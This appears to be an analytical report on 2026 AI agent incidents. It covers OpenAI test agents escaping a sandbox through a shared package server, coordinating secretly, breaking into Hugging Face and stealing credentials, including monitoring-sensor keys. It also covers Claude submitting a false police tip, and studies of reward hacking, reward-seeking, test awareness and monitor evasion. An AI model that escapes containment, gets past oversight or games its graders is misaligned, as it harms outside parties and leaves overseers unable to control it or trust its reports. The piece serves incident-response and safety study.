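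This reverses the usual burden of proof. In most security teams, an analyst who wants to shut down an important system has to show that something is wrong. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious network activity to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Under the new rule, uncertainty would have been enough to require a pause, and the activity was real. But the rule would have helped only if the monitor had given the alert the highest priority.

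OpenAI has since added automatic stops for cases in which people respond too slowly. In August it was still working on software to end evaluations when nobody answers a page. Its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, extend automatic stops to training. 卜 reports that a run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, and that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and research workloads have a mechanism that ends a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

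Schwartau's rule helps show which incidents this would stop. In the slowest case that meets OpenAI's targets, staff learn of the problem 30 minutes after a monitor picks up the activity, spend another 30 minutes deciding what to do, and need 35 seconds to stop the model. Detection and response then take about an hour. In July, about 19 hours passed between an agent finding Hugging Face credentials and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production systems, so an hour would have been fast enough. But an hour would be far too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database. For the fastest actions, the automatic stop on internet access therefore matters more than the paging system.

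The rule's main weakness is false alarms. Pausing a large training run wastes expensive computing time, so staff who repeatedly have to pause runs for false alarms will be under pressure to call an alert false without good evidence. Target switched off an automatic feature, and SOCs often do this because of false alarms. OpenAI reduces the number of pages by passing each case through several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It hasn't said how many of the resulting pages are false, so it is hard to predict whether staff will keep following the pause rule in daily use.

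### Severity levels and the right to decide

Staff use an incident's severity level to decide how fast to act and whom to involve. Security teams often base the level on damage, such as how many systems are down or how many records an intruder took. This can be misleading for agents, because an agent that gets out of its sandbox and does nothing else has caused no damage but has shown that the sandbox doesn't work.

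OpenAI is therefore developing triggers based on behaviour, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security controls. An unsuccessful attempt would count. This fits the evidence from July, when the agents began coordinating well before the damage.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* combines both approaches for governments. It proposes a five-level scale for harm, preceded by a check for a few conditions that require immediate escalation even if no one has confirmed harm. These include the theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control over its system. The reasoning is that little time remains to intervene in such cases, and no single organisation can see the whole danger. A company could use the same design for its own agents, with a short list of events that always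 alert a person immediately and a scale for everything else.

OpenAI plans to specify who may act on these levels, including who can pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Its paged responders can already end an experiment. Under the September guidelines, someone outside the training team also writes a report arguing against the safety case before training begins or continues, and senior leaders then review it. According to 卜, each reviewer, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If a new problem later undermines the safety case, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all the affected training.

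This rightly makes it easier to stop a run than to start one, because a needless pause wastes time and money, while a needless restart may give an agent another chance to break into something. Johnson reports that under the federal guidance, executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, after hearing the risks. This is good advice for restarts, but requiring an executive's approval before a pause would slow the response at the worst moment. Companies should let the on-call engineer pause first and have executives decide how long the pause lasts.

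### When an agent resists

All these arrangements depend on the agent stopping when somebody ends its run. In more serious cases, which researchers call loss of control, people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce this risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes how to match the response to the type of event and links three severity classes to specific scenarios.

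Gruetzemacher divides the incidents that people can still manage into accidental and adversarial ones. Accidental loss of control calls for automated circuit breakers, which cut off a system when it crosses a set limit. Adversarial loss of control, in which the system works against the people trying to control it, calls for measures that escalate in steps.

This distinction adds to the classic cycle because different agents call for different responses. A circuit breaker would be enough for the coding agent with the stray key, which had no plan beyond passing its test. It may fail against an agent that has copied itself to another company's servers, because the breaker controls only the original. Responders would then need help from the owners of those servers, and perhaps later from network providers or the government.

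Responders often won't know at first which type of incident they are facing. OpenAI's agents falsified records and coordinated in secret, which looks adversarial, but they apparently did so to score well on a test. A responder with 30 minutes to decide cannot determine what an agent is trying to achieve. It therefore makes sense to trip the circuit breaker in every case and check from outside the agent's environment that the activity has stopped. If it hasn't, responders should treat the incident as adversarial and escalate, whatever the agent's reasoning appears to show.

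## What did prevention, detection and response each do in the agent incidents of 2026?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of prevention, detection and response against AI agents. The same agents got past the defences of two companies, which both later published timelines. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that it never meant to release. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared package server.

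Most entries in this table come from OpenAI's technical report. All times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first request on an improvised message board on the package server | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
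| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the server | – |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | – |
| 5 July | – | Responders found the compromise and took the server offline |
| 6 July, 01:16 | – | A rebuilt server came online |
| 7 July | – | Hacking tests resumed |
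| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | – |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems | – |
| 13 July | Copied private source code | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Made unusual identity-related requests inside OpenAI | An alert went off |
| 19 July, 17:37 | – | OpenAI began stopping the runs |
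| 20 July | – | OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face |

### Prevention: 47 hours

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of its usual preventive measures for the test. Its products use classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests, but with those running, the test would not have measured the models' full ability. This was reasonable, but it meant that prevention depended mostly on the sandbox and the network controls.

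The repaired barrier lasted 46 hours and 50 minutes, from when the rebuilt server came online to when the agents regained internet access. This overstates how long it withstood the agents, because the hacking tests did not resume until 7 July, and the agents in those tests needed at most 24 hours and 6 minutes to reach the internet. METR gives both 7 and 8 July as the start of the runs, but only the earlier date easily fits with internet access at six minutes past midnight on 8 July.

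Some barriers held for a while. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. On 9 July the network controls blocked an agent that had already taken over the machine hosting its sandbox, although it later found another way out. The agents also tried that day to regain administrator rights on the package server, but did not succeed until 13 July. Under Schwartau's rule, such delays are useful only if somebody detects the attempts and responds in time, and nobody at OpenAI was responding.

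Hugging Face's internal barriers failed quickly. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a company blog's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), attributes the largest jump in access to an old configuration mistake. A shared connector had far more authority than it needed, so one stolen credential gave access to several groups of machines. Limiting the connector to the access it needed, a practice called least privilege, would have reduced the damage even if nobody had anticipated an attack by AI agents.

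The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or published software. SANS relays Hugging Face's statement that no user data was taken, but that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that a 731 MB private benchmark file was downloaded from a user's account.

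### Detection at OpenAI: eleven and a half days

The alert of 19 July came 11 days, 11 hours and 57 minutes after the agents returned to the internet. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost six days.

The alert went off because agents were making unusual requests inside OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI states was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Investigators connected the two the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. If the agents had left OpenAI's internal systems alone on 19 July, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done elsewhere. The eleven and a half days are therefore the time OpenAI took to notice that something was wrong, and it discovered the attack itself partly by luck.

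OpenAI also had a clue from outside. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents, apparently built on tools for security research, had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether its data was affected, and apparently did not yet suspect its own agents.

Detection worked better before July than the long delay suggests. There was the sighting in May, and responders to the alert of 27 June worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. After the outage, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken over the server. But OpenAI writes that at the time of the repairs, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant.

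All three security alerts came at weekends, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI does not say whether this affected the response, but agents keep working at weekends, so a monitoring team needs staff then too.

### METR's count

METR's investigators, two of its own staff and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and found that the company had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

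These numbers make the lack of detection look worse, because misconduct was common enough to find by random sampling. In the earlier example of ten harmful sessions in a million, reading a random sample would have been almost useless. But if OpenAI launched 40,000 agents, 3% of them used the board, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of those agents. Many of the agents that used the board wrote excitedly about finding the others. OpenAI could have found this without a very accurate monitor, by having a person or program read a modest number of research transcripts.

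METR and OpenAI disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to do. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models determined to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, since many already believed their own tasks were impossible. A detection rule based on OpenAI's first explanation might monitor access to the answer files but miss agents probing the scorer.

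METR's evidence has limits, most of which METR describes. OpenAI chose the dates to investigate, and the two organizations agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says that this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

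METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

The most important limit on using METR's findings to judge which defence failed is their scope. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, and the May sighting and the 19 July alert fell outside the dates it covered. Its findings are good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but the account of what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, comes from OpenAI.

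### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which AI models sort through security records and connect related signals. According to SANS, each of the agents' early probes was too weak a signal for anyone to have escalated on its own.

Accounts differ on what went wrong after that. noze blames a failure to connect the signals during the attack. PacketSafari (2026) says the system did connect them into a coherent picture of an attack, but gave the result too low a priority and did not wake the on-call team quickly enough. PacketSafari's account fits better with Hugging Face's own disclosure that the connected signals revealed the compromise. It also fits the company's fix. The agents had done most of their damage on a Saturday and Sunday, and a severe signal is now supposed to page somebody within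 minutes on any day of the week.

A company can collect all the telemetry it needs and still fail to see what is in it. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators recovered the rest from the same logs only after they had worked out the encoding.

Hugging Face was still much faster than OpenAI. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access and about 58 hours after the first secrets leaked. OpenAI began stopping its runs eight and a half days after the same leak.

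The comparison makes Hugging Face's response look slightly more effective than it was, because the attack was already shrinking when Hugging Face cut the connection. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, but it does not know why. Hugging Face's reconstruction shows 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, so some of the decline probably had nothing to do with its defences.

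### Response: five and a half hours

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July. For a security team on a Sunday, with an ambiguous alert, that is a respectable time. It was too slow for these agents:

- 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert: agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. They included credentials for sensors belonging to the company's own monitoring tool.
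- 15:59: agents took full control of a machine outside their container.
- 16:48: an agent created an administrator account on the package server. Responders deleted it eight hours later.

Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems therefore came after detection. The theft of sensor credentials is the most worrying part, because an intruder that can interfere with monitoring can also delay the next detection.

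The agents reached the internet about 77 hours before they first obtained Hugging Face's secrets. To protect Hugging Face, OpenAI had to detect the escape and stop the runs within that time. OpenAI took about 282 hours, so even an instant response to the alert of 19 July would have been more than a week late.

By the early hours of 20 July, responders were disabling 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but it then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. An operator cannot be sure that a shutdown is complete without a list of running models, which belongs to Identify in NIST's framework.

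Hugging Face's responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and asked leading commercial AI models for help. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let the team do in hours what would usually take days.

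The agents had also scattered pieces of test code across Hugging Face's systems. SANS reports that responders could not tell this code from real hidden malware, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Rob T. Lee, who wrote the SANS article, also co-wrote the post-mortem it describes, and he advises readers to discount his enthusiasm for it. Still, two of the post-mortem's lessons take little effort to follow. Before an incident, responders should test a model they can run themselves, and they should be ready to rebuild machines when they cannot trust what they find on them.

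### Was the sandbox to blame?

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, describes the incident in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* as an ordinary failure of isolation. OpenAI had separated the agents from one another but gave them all access to a shared component with a network connection. Browser designers have long assumed that somebody will escape the sandbox, so they put further barriers behind it and watch for escapes. Horatau argues that OpenAI did not build its environment on that assumption, although it was testing models trained to find and exploit flaws.

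Nobody can patch an unknown flaw, but a company can keep agents away from software they don't need to reach. Agents had already reached the internet through the same server in May, although OpenAI's first disclosure called the environment "highly isolated" and emphasised that the models had found a previously unknown flaw. After the compromise in June, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about but kept the server. It removed the server from the environment only after 20 July.

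OpenAI has since concluded that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The July incident is weak evidence for this because the environment had an obvious hole. The better evidence came in October, when OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of the hardened environments that replaced it.

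OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* also attributes the incident to models that resort to unacceptable strategies when tasks are hard. The company had first seen it mainly as a security problem. The behavior that training had reinforced in the models contributed, and so did the test itself. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an accepted way to report them, would have been an easy preventive measure.

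### Monitoring or escalation?

Weak isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why the activity lasted from May to July. Two other explanations address its duration, each for a different period.

Advisers at IANS, a cybersecurity research and advisory firm, argue that escalation failed, which is the best explanation for the period up to 7 July. By then, OpenAI's staff had seen the message board twice and found that agents had taken over a server. The company repaired the server and restarted the same kind of test within two days. More telemetry would not have changed much, because the people who had the important facts either did not pass them on or did not see what they implied. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

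The decision of 27 June makes more sense given how security teams usually work. Companies often hire testers to attack their networks, and an analyst who traces a suspicious scan to an authorised test can normally close the case. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the scan to a test, but they mistakenly accepted that as an explanation when the test itself had become an intrusion. They should have asked whether the test was supposed to scan that network at all.

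After 8 July, the lack of monitoring was a bigger factor. For eleven and a half days, no OpenAI alert about the new message board or the internet access seems to have reached a responder, so responders had nothing to escalate until Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI was not yet monitoring the written reasoning in which these agents discussed their plans.

Fixing only one of these problems might not have been enough. With better monitoring, staff might have received an early alert in July but dismissed it as normal for a hacking test, as they did on 27 June. Better escalation would not have helped without monitoring, because staff would have had no alert to escalate. Closing the route through the shared server would probably have stopped this attack without either improvement, which is a strong point in Horatau's favour. But if the agents had kept looking for another route, the organisation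 would still have been slow to notice and slow to act.

Hugging Face's case also suggests a problem with escalation. If PacketSafari is right, the company had the telemetry and its software recognised the attack, but the warning did not reach a person in time.

### OpenAI's estimate of its new monitoring

OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI is an interested party, and even if its estimate is right, the page might have protected Hugging Face but come too late for the first outside victim. The first secrets leaked from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents might already have been on the internet for two days. At 08:30 on 9 July they had run their first code inside an application that another company's customer was hosting on the cloud service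 Modal. OpenAI's statement does not establish whether the page would have come before that intrusion.

Paging staff also protects nobody if they let the run continue, as they did on 27 June. The estimate is therefore persuasive only when combined with OpenAI's later pause rule. With both the page and the rule, a full day's warning would have been ample time to protect Hugging Face.

### Harm without an escape

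In another 2026 case, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. None of the agents escaped from a sandbox, so they must have acted through access they already had.

A stronger sandbox would not have prevented these actions, and monitoring for escape attempts would not have detected them. The institute's figure therefore shows that containment is only part of the problem, which is easy to miss from the Hugging Face case alone. An operator that gives an agent internet access has to limit what the agent may do there, for example by letting it read pages but not submit forms, and has to check its actions against its task.

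Anthropic's disclosures show that agents' unintended actions can go unnoticed for a long time. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during both tests and the company's internal work. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

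In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". That is about five times as long as OpenAI's eleven and a half days, although the two figures are not strictly comparable, because only Anthropic's includes the time taken to report the event.

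The false tip may have taken so long to find because it was a tiny event compared with the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents breaking into servers eventually cause outages and strange network traffic, but one form submitted to a public website looks like any other web request. Faster detection would have let Anthropic warn the police sooner, but it would not have prevented the message. Anthropic therefore responded with a preventive measure, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

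## Do AI agents adapt to the defences around them?

After their incidents, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic made fixes that addressed what agents had already done. Those fixes will keep working only if later agents don't find ways round them. Human attackers also adapt to defences, and security teams have dealt with that for decades, so the comparison with cybersecurity doesn't fail just because agents can adapt.

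The Conficker worm is a well-documented case of attackers adapting to a defence. This malicious software began spreading in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 internet domain names and tried them in search of instructions from the worm's creators. Defenders worked out the calculation, and in February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition that was registering the names before the creators could use them. Within about a month, the creators had released a version that calculated 50,000 names a day, of which each machine tried 500.

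Conficker's creators had to study the defence and write the new code themselves, and Microsoft did nothing to make them better at it. The developer of an AI agent can accidentally make the agent better at getting round defences, if training rewards it for getting round a limit. However, agents are usually less able than human intruders to learn from failed attempts, because a released model normally stays the same until its developer updates it, and a new run usually starts with no memory of earlier ones.

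Agents can still adapt by four routes, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Route | Where the lesson is kept | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trying another way within a run | The text the agent is working with | Several documented cases |
| Passing findings between runs | Files or messages that other agents can read | One large, well-documented case |
| Earning reward in training for getting round a limit | The model's weights | OpenAI's reviews of its own training, and experiments |
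| Learning about published defences from training text | The model's weights | Experiments that make it plausible |

### Another way within the same run

An agent doesn't need training to adapt within a run. When a command fails, the error message becomes part of the text the agent uses to choose its next step. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried to work around the block with other commands.

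Agents that rarely give up have more chances to adapt to defences. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files that it could not reach, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, but failed, to reach the internet through the package server. In the July hacking tests, agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the unauthorised message board. Limiting the length of a run is therefore a simple defence, although it also stops agents from finishing some hard but legitimate tasks. Detection rules work better against agents that adapt if they rely on signals that are hard to change, such as a login to the database.

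Agents can adapt to a defence that doesn't exist. Each task in the July test required the agent to submit a secret value as proof that it had broken into a system. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce these values without breaking into anything. They could apparently have passed by submitting them, but they had concluded from the paper describing the test that the scorer would also check how they obtained the values. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer did not check this.

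The agents spent the following days on ways to fool this imaginary check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. A burglar who sees an alarm sign may move on to another house, even if there is no alarm, but these agents had no other target, so they kept the same goal and chose a more ambitious method. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to rely on bluffing.

### Findings passed from run to run

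The message board let one run continue where another had stopped, which the agents usually could not do. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. One agent then became the main coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that the others could learn from the results.

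Criminals also share tools and stolen passwords, though few would give up their own payoff for strangers. The agents were fast, too. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, agents in separate test runs reproduced the method.

This route needs a channel, so an operator can close it by isolating runs properly. That is hard because agents can create channels by accident. OpenAI found rare cases in training where agents left notes in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they could collaborate there. Wiping shared storage between runs would remove such notes but would not separate agents running at the same time.

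### Reward for getting round a limit

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but the automated grader often checks only the result. If an agent gets the right result by accessing something it shouldn't, training reinforces that behaviour too.

OpenAI found examples in the training of the models behind the July incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another, a post on a practice social media site had to show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time.

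Such rewards could change a model quickly. Suppose that a model probes for a way round some limit in 2% of its attempts at a task, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. After each round, the model learns to copy its successful attempts in proportion to how common they were. The odds of probing then grow by a factor of 60/40 = 1.5 per round. After ten rounds they have grown about 58-fold, and 54% of attempts involve probing. Real training is more complicated, but whether probing becomes more or less common still depends on whether it helps the model succeed. If the limit holds and probing only wastes time, the same process makes probing rarer. A weak barrier can therefore do more harm in training than in ordinary use, because training makes an agent that gets through it more likely to try the next one.

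OpenAI's records fit this pattern. The company reviewed past training using its models' written reasoning and found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure rose during part of one training run. That run contributed to the research model behind most of the July activity. Probing was especially common when a tool or internet connection the agent expected was missing or broken. Cheating also increased. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but its more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The agents that regained internet access after the July rebuild were running a model trained in this way.

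This is good evidence that the behaviour increased, but weaker evidence of why. A model becomes more capable during training, and a more capable agent may probe more even if nobody rewards probing. OpenAI also relied on what models wrote down, so it may have missed some probing early or late in the run. Repeating the training with the loopholes closed would settle whether rewards caused the increase, but would be very expensive for a frontier model.

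Researchers can run that comparison on small models. *Steering RL Training* rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving programming problems, but left a loophole that let it tamper with the test that checked its answers. In every run the model learned to tamper within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it then did so 79% of the time. A successful countermeasure has to match the results of the comparison model, which the researchers trained without the loophole.

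*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a similar experiment at a much larger scale. Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, or of a desire for reward beyond the current task. Because they chose the environments for their loopholes, the result shows what a high rate of rewarded cheating can do, but not how much harm the occasional missed loophole does in ordinary training.

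### Defences described in training text

Models learn from web text, which includes papers about monitors, descriptions of alignment tests and reports on incidents. A future model might therefore know about a defence before encountering it. Researchers already take precautions against this. For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) chose two Claude models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the test scenarios, so the models could not have read about them.

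Experiments discussed below show that documents about graders can change a model's behaviour, but they used thousands of documents making the same point, while a real monitor might be described on only a few pages among billions. The July agents did act on a published description of a test, but they may have read it during the run rather than in training. There seems to be no documented case of an agent evading a real monitor because of something it learned from training text. It is sensible for operators to keep alert thresholds and decoy locations private, but the evidence is too weak to justify secrecy about general methods, which other defenders need.

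### Following the grader

A model rewarded for good behaviour in training might learn the goals its developer intended, or it might learn to do whatever earns a high score, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed a model's beliefs to test whether it does what its automated grader rewards. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then attempted a coding task that they could finish only by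 breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows its grader, the first copy should break the promise much more often than the second.

The set-up avoids two sources of misleading results. The researchers put the preferences into training documents rather than instructions, because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as part of a test. They also gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may treat that as everyone's preference.

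The method was applied to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

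Swapping the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one.

Other results support this. On harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, its choices changed comparatively little. A different model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86. To check their method, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority, and the method identified the right one each time.

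The study is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it always does. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The replication was small and done during a training course, and Olmo's training may have differed in ways that matter. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

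Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a grader. A reward-seeking agent may therefore behave well where it believes it is monitored and less predictably elsewhere. The operator's defences would then shape the agent's behaviour only where the agent knows about them.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

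If a developer spreads the same amount of training over 1,000 kinds of task instead of ten, the agent gets a hundredth as much practice at a trick that works on only one kind. It still gets as much practice as before at working out what the grader wants, because that habit is useful on every task.

*Physics of RL* had earlier proposed the same hypothesis, based on a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough. On logarithmic scales, the variety needed plotted against the initial rarity of reward-seeking is roughly a straight line. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start therefore multiplies the variety needed by a roughly fixed factor, but never rules out reward-seeking becoming dominant.

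This is awkward for developers, because variety also helps with safety. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to Anthropic's safety training substantially reduced misconduct by agents. Both findings can be true, because good conduct is also a strategy that works in many environments, provided the graders reward it. But a reward-seeker would score just as well in those environments, so developers can't tell which kind of model they have just by adding variety.

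### Knowing that it is a test

Reward-seeking is harder to detect if the model can tell when someone is testing it. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

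A model can be aware of a test without writing about it, so counting only written mentions will underestimate awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching, though bad behaviour is still informative. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily mean the model is hiding anything, since a well-behaved model may recognise it too. Operators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real sessions. They can also compare test results with records of daily use, where the agent has less reason to suspect a test.

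### The defender's dilemma

When a security team catches an intruder, it can write a rule to catch the next one. A developer that catches its own agent misbehaving can do the same, and can also train the model not to repeat the behaviour. After July, OpenAI said it would use reward models throughout its reinforcement learning to discourage misaligned behaviour, which is a sensible way to use what the incidents revealed.

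But correction may remove the visible behaviour without removing the tendency behind it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat undetected. Correction can also fail without any concealment because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the model may only learn what graders reward in one kind of situation. For example, the coding agent from the earlier case might learn that using a stray database key loses points, but still use a stray email key.

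Suppose 100 runs in a sample involve misconduct. Monitor A catches 80 of them, and the developer trains the model on those cases. Monitor B, which the developer never uses in training, catches half of all misconduct. The table gives three possible results.

| Result of the training | Runs with misconduct | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tendency is gone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the kind that A can see is gone | 20 | 0 | 10 |
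| Some of the visible misconduct has become hidden | 50 | 0 | 25 |

Monitor A reports complete success every time, so only monitor B can show the difference. By contrast, when defenders try to remove an intruder from a network, a drop in alerts is at least some evidence that the intruder has gone.

Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also included explanations of the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. But training on scenarios so similar to the test did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. The researchers call such training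 risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

### Possible ways out

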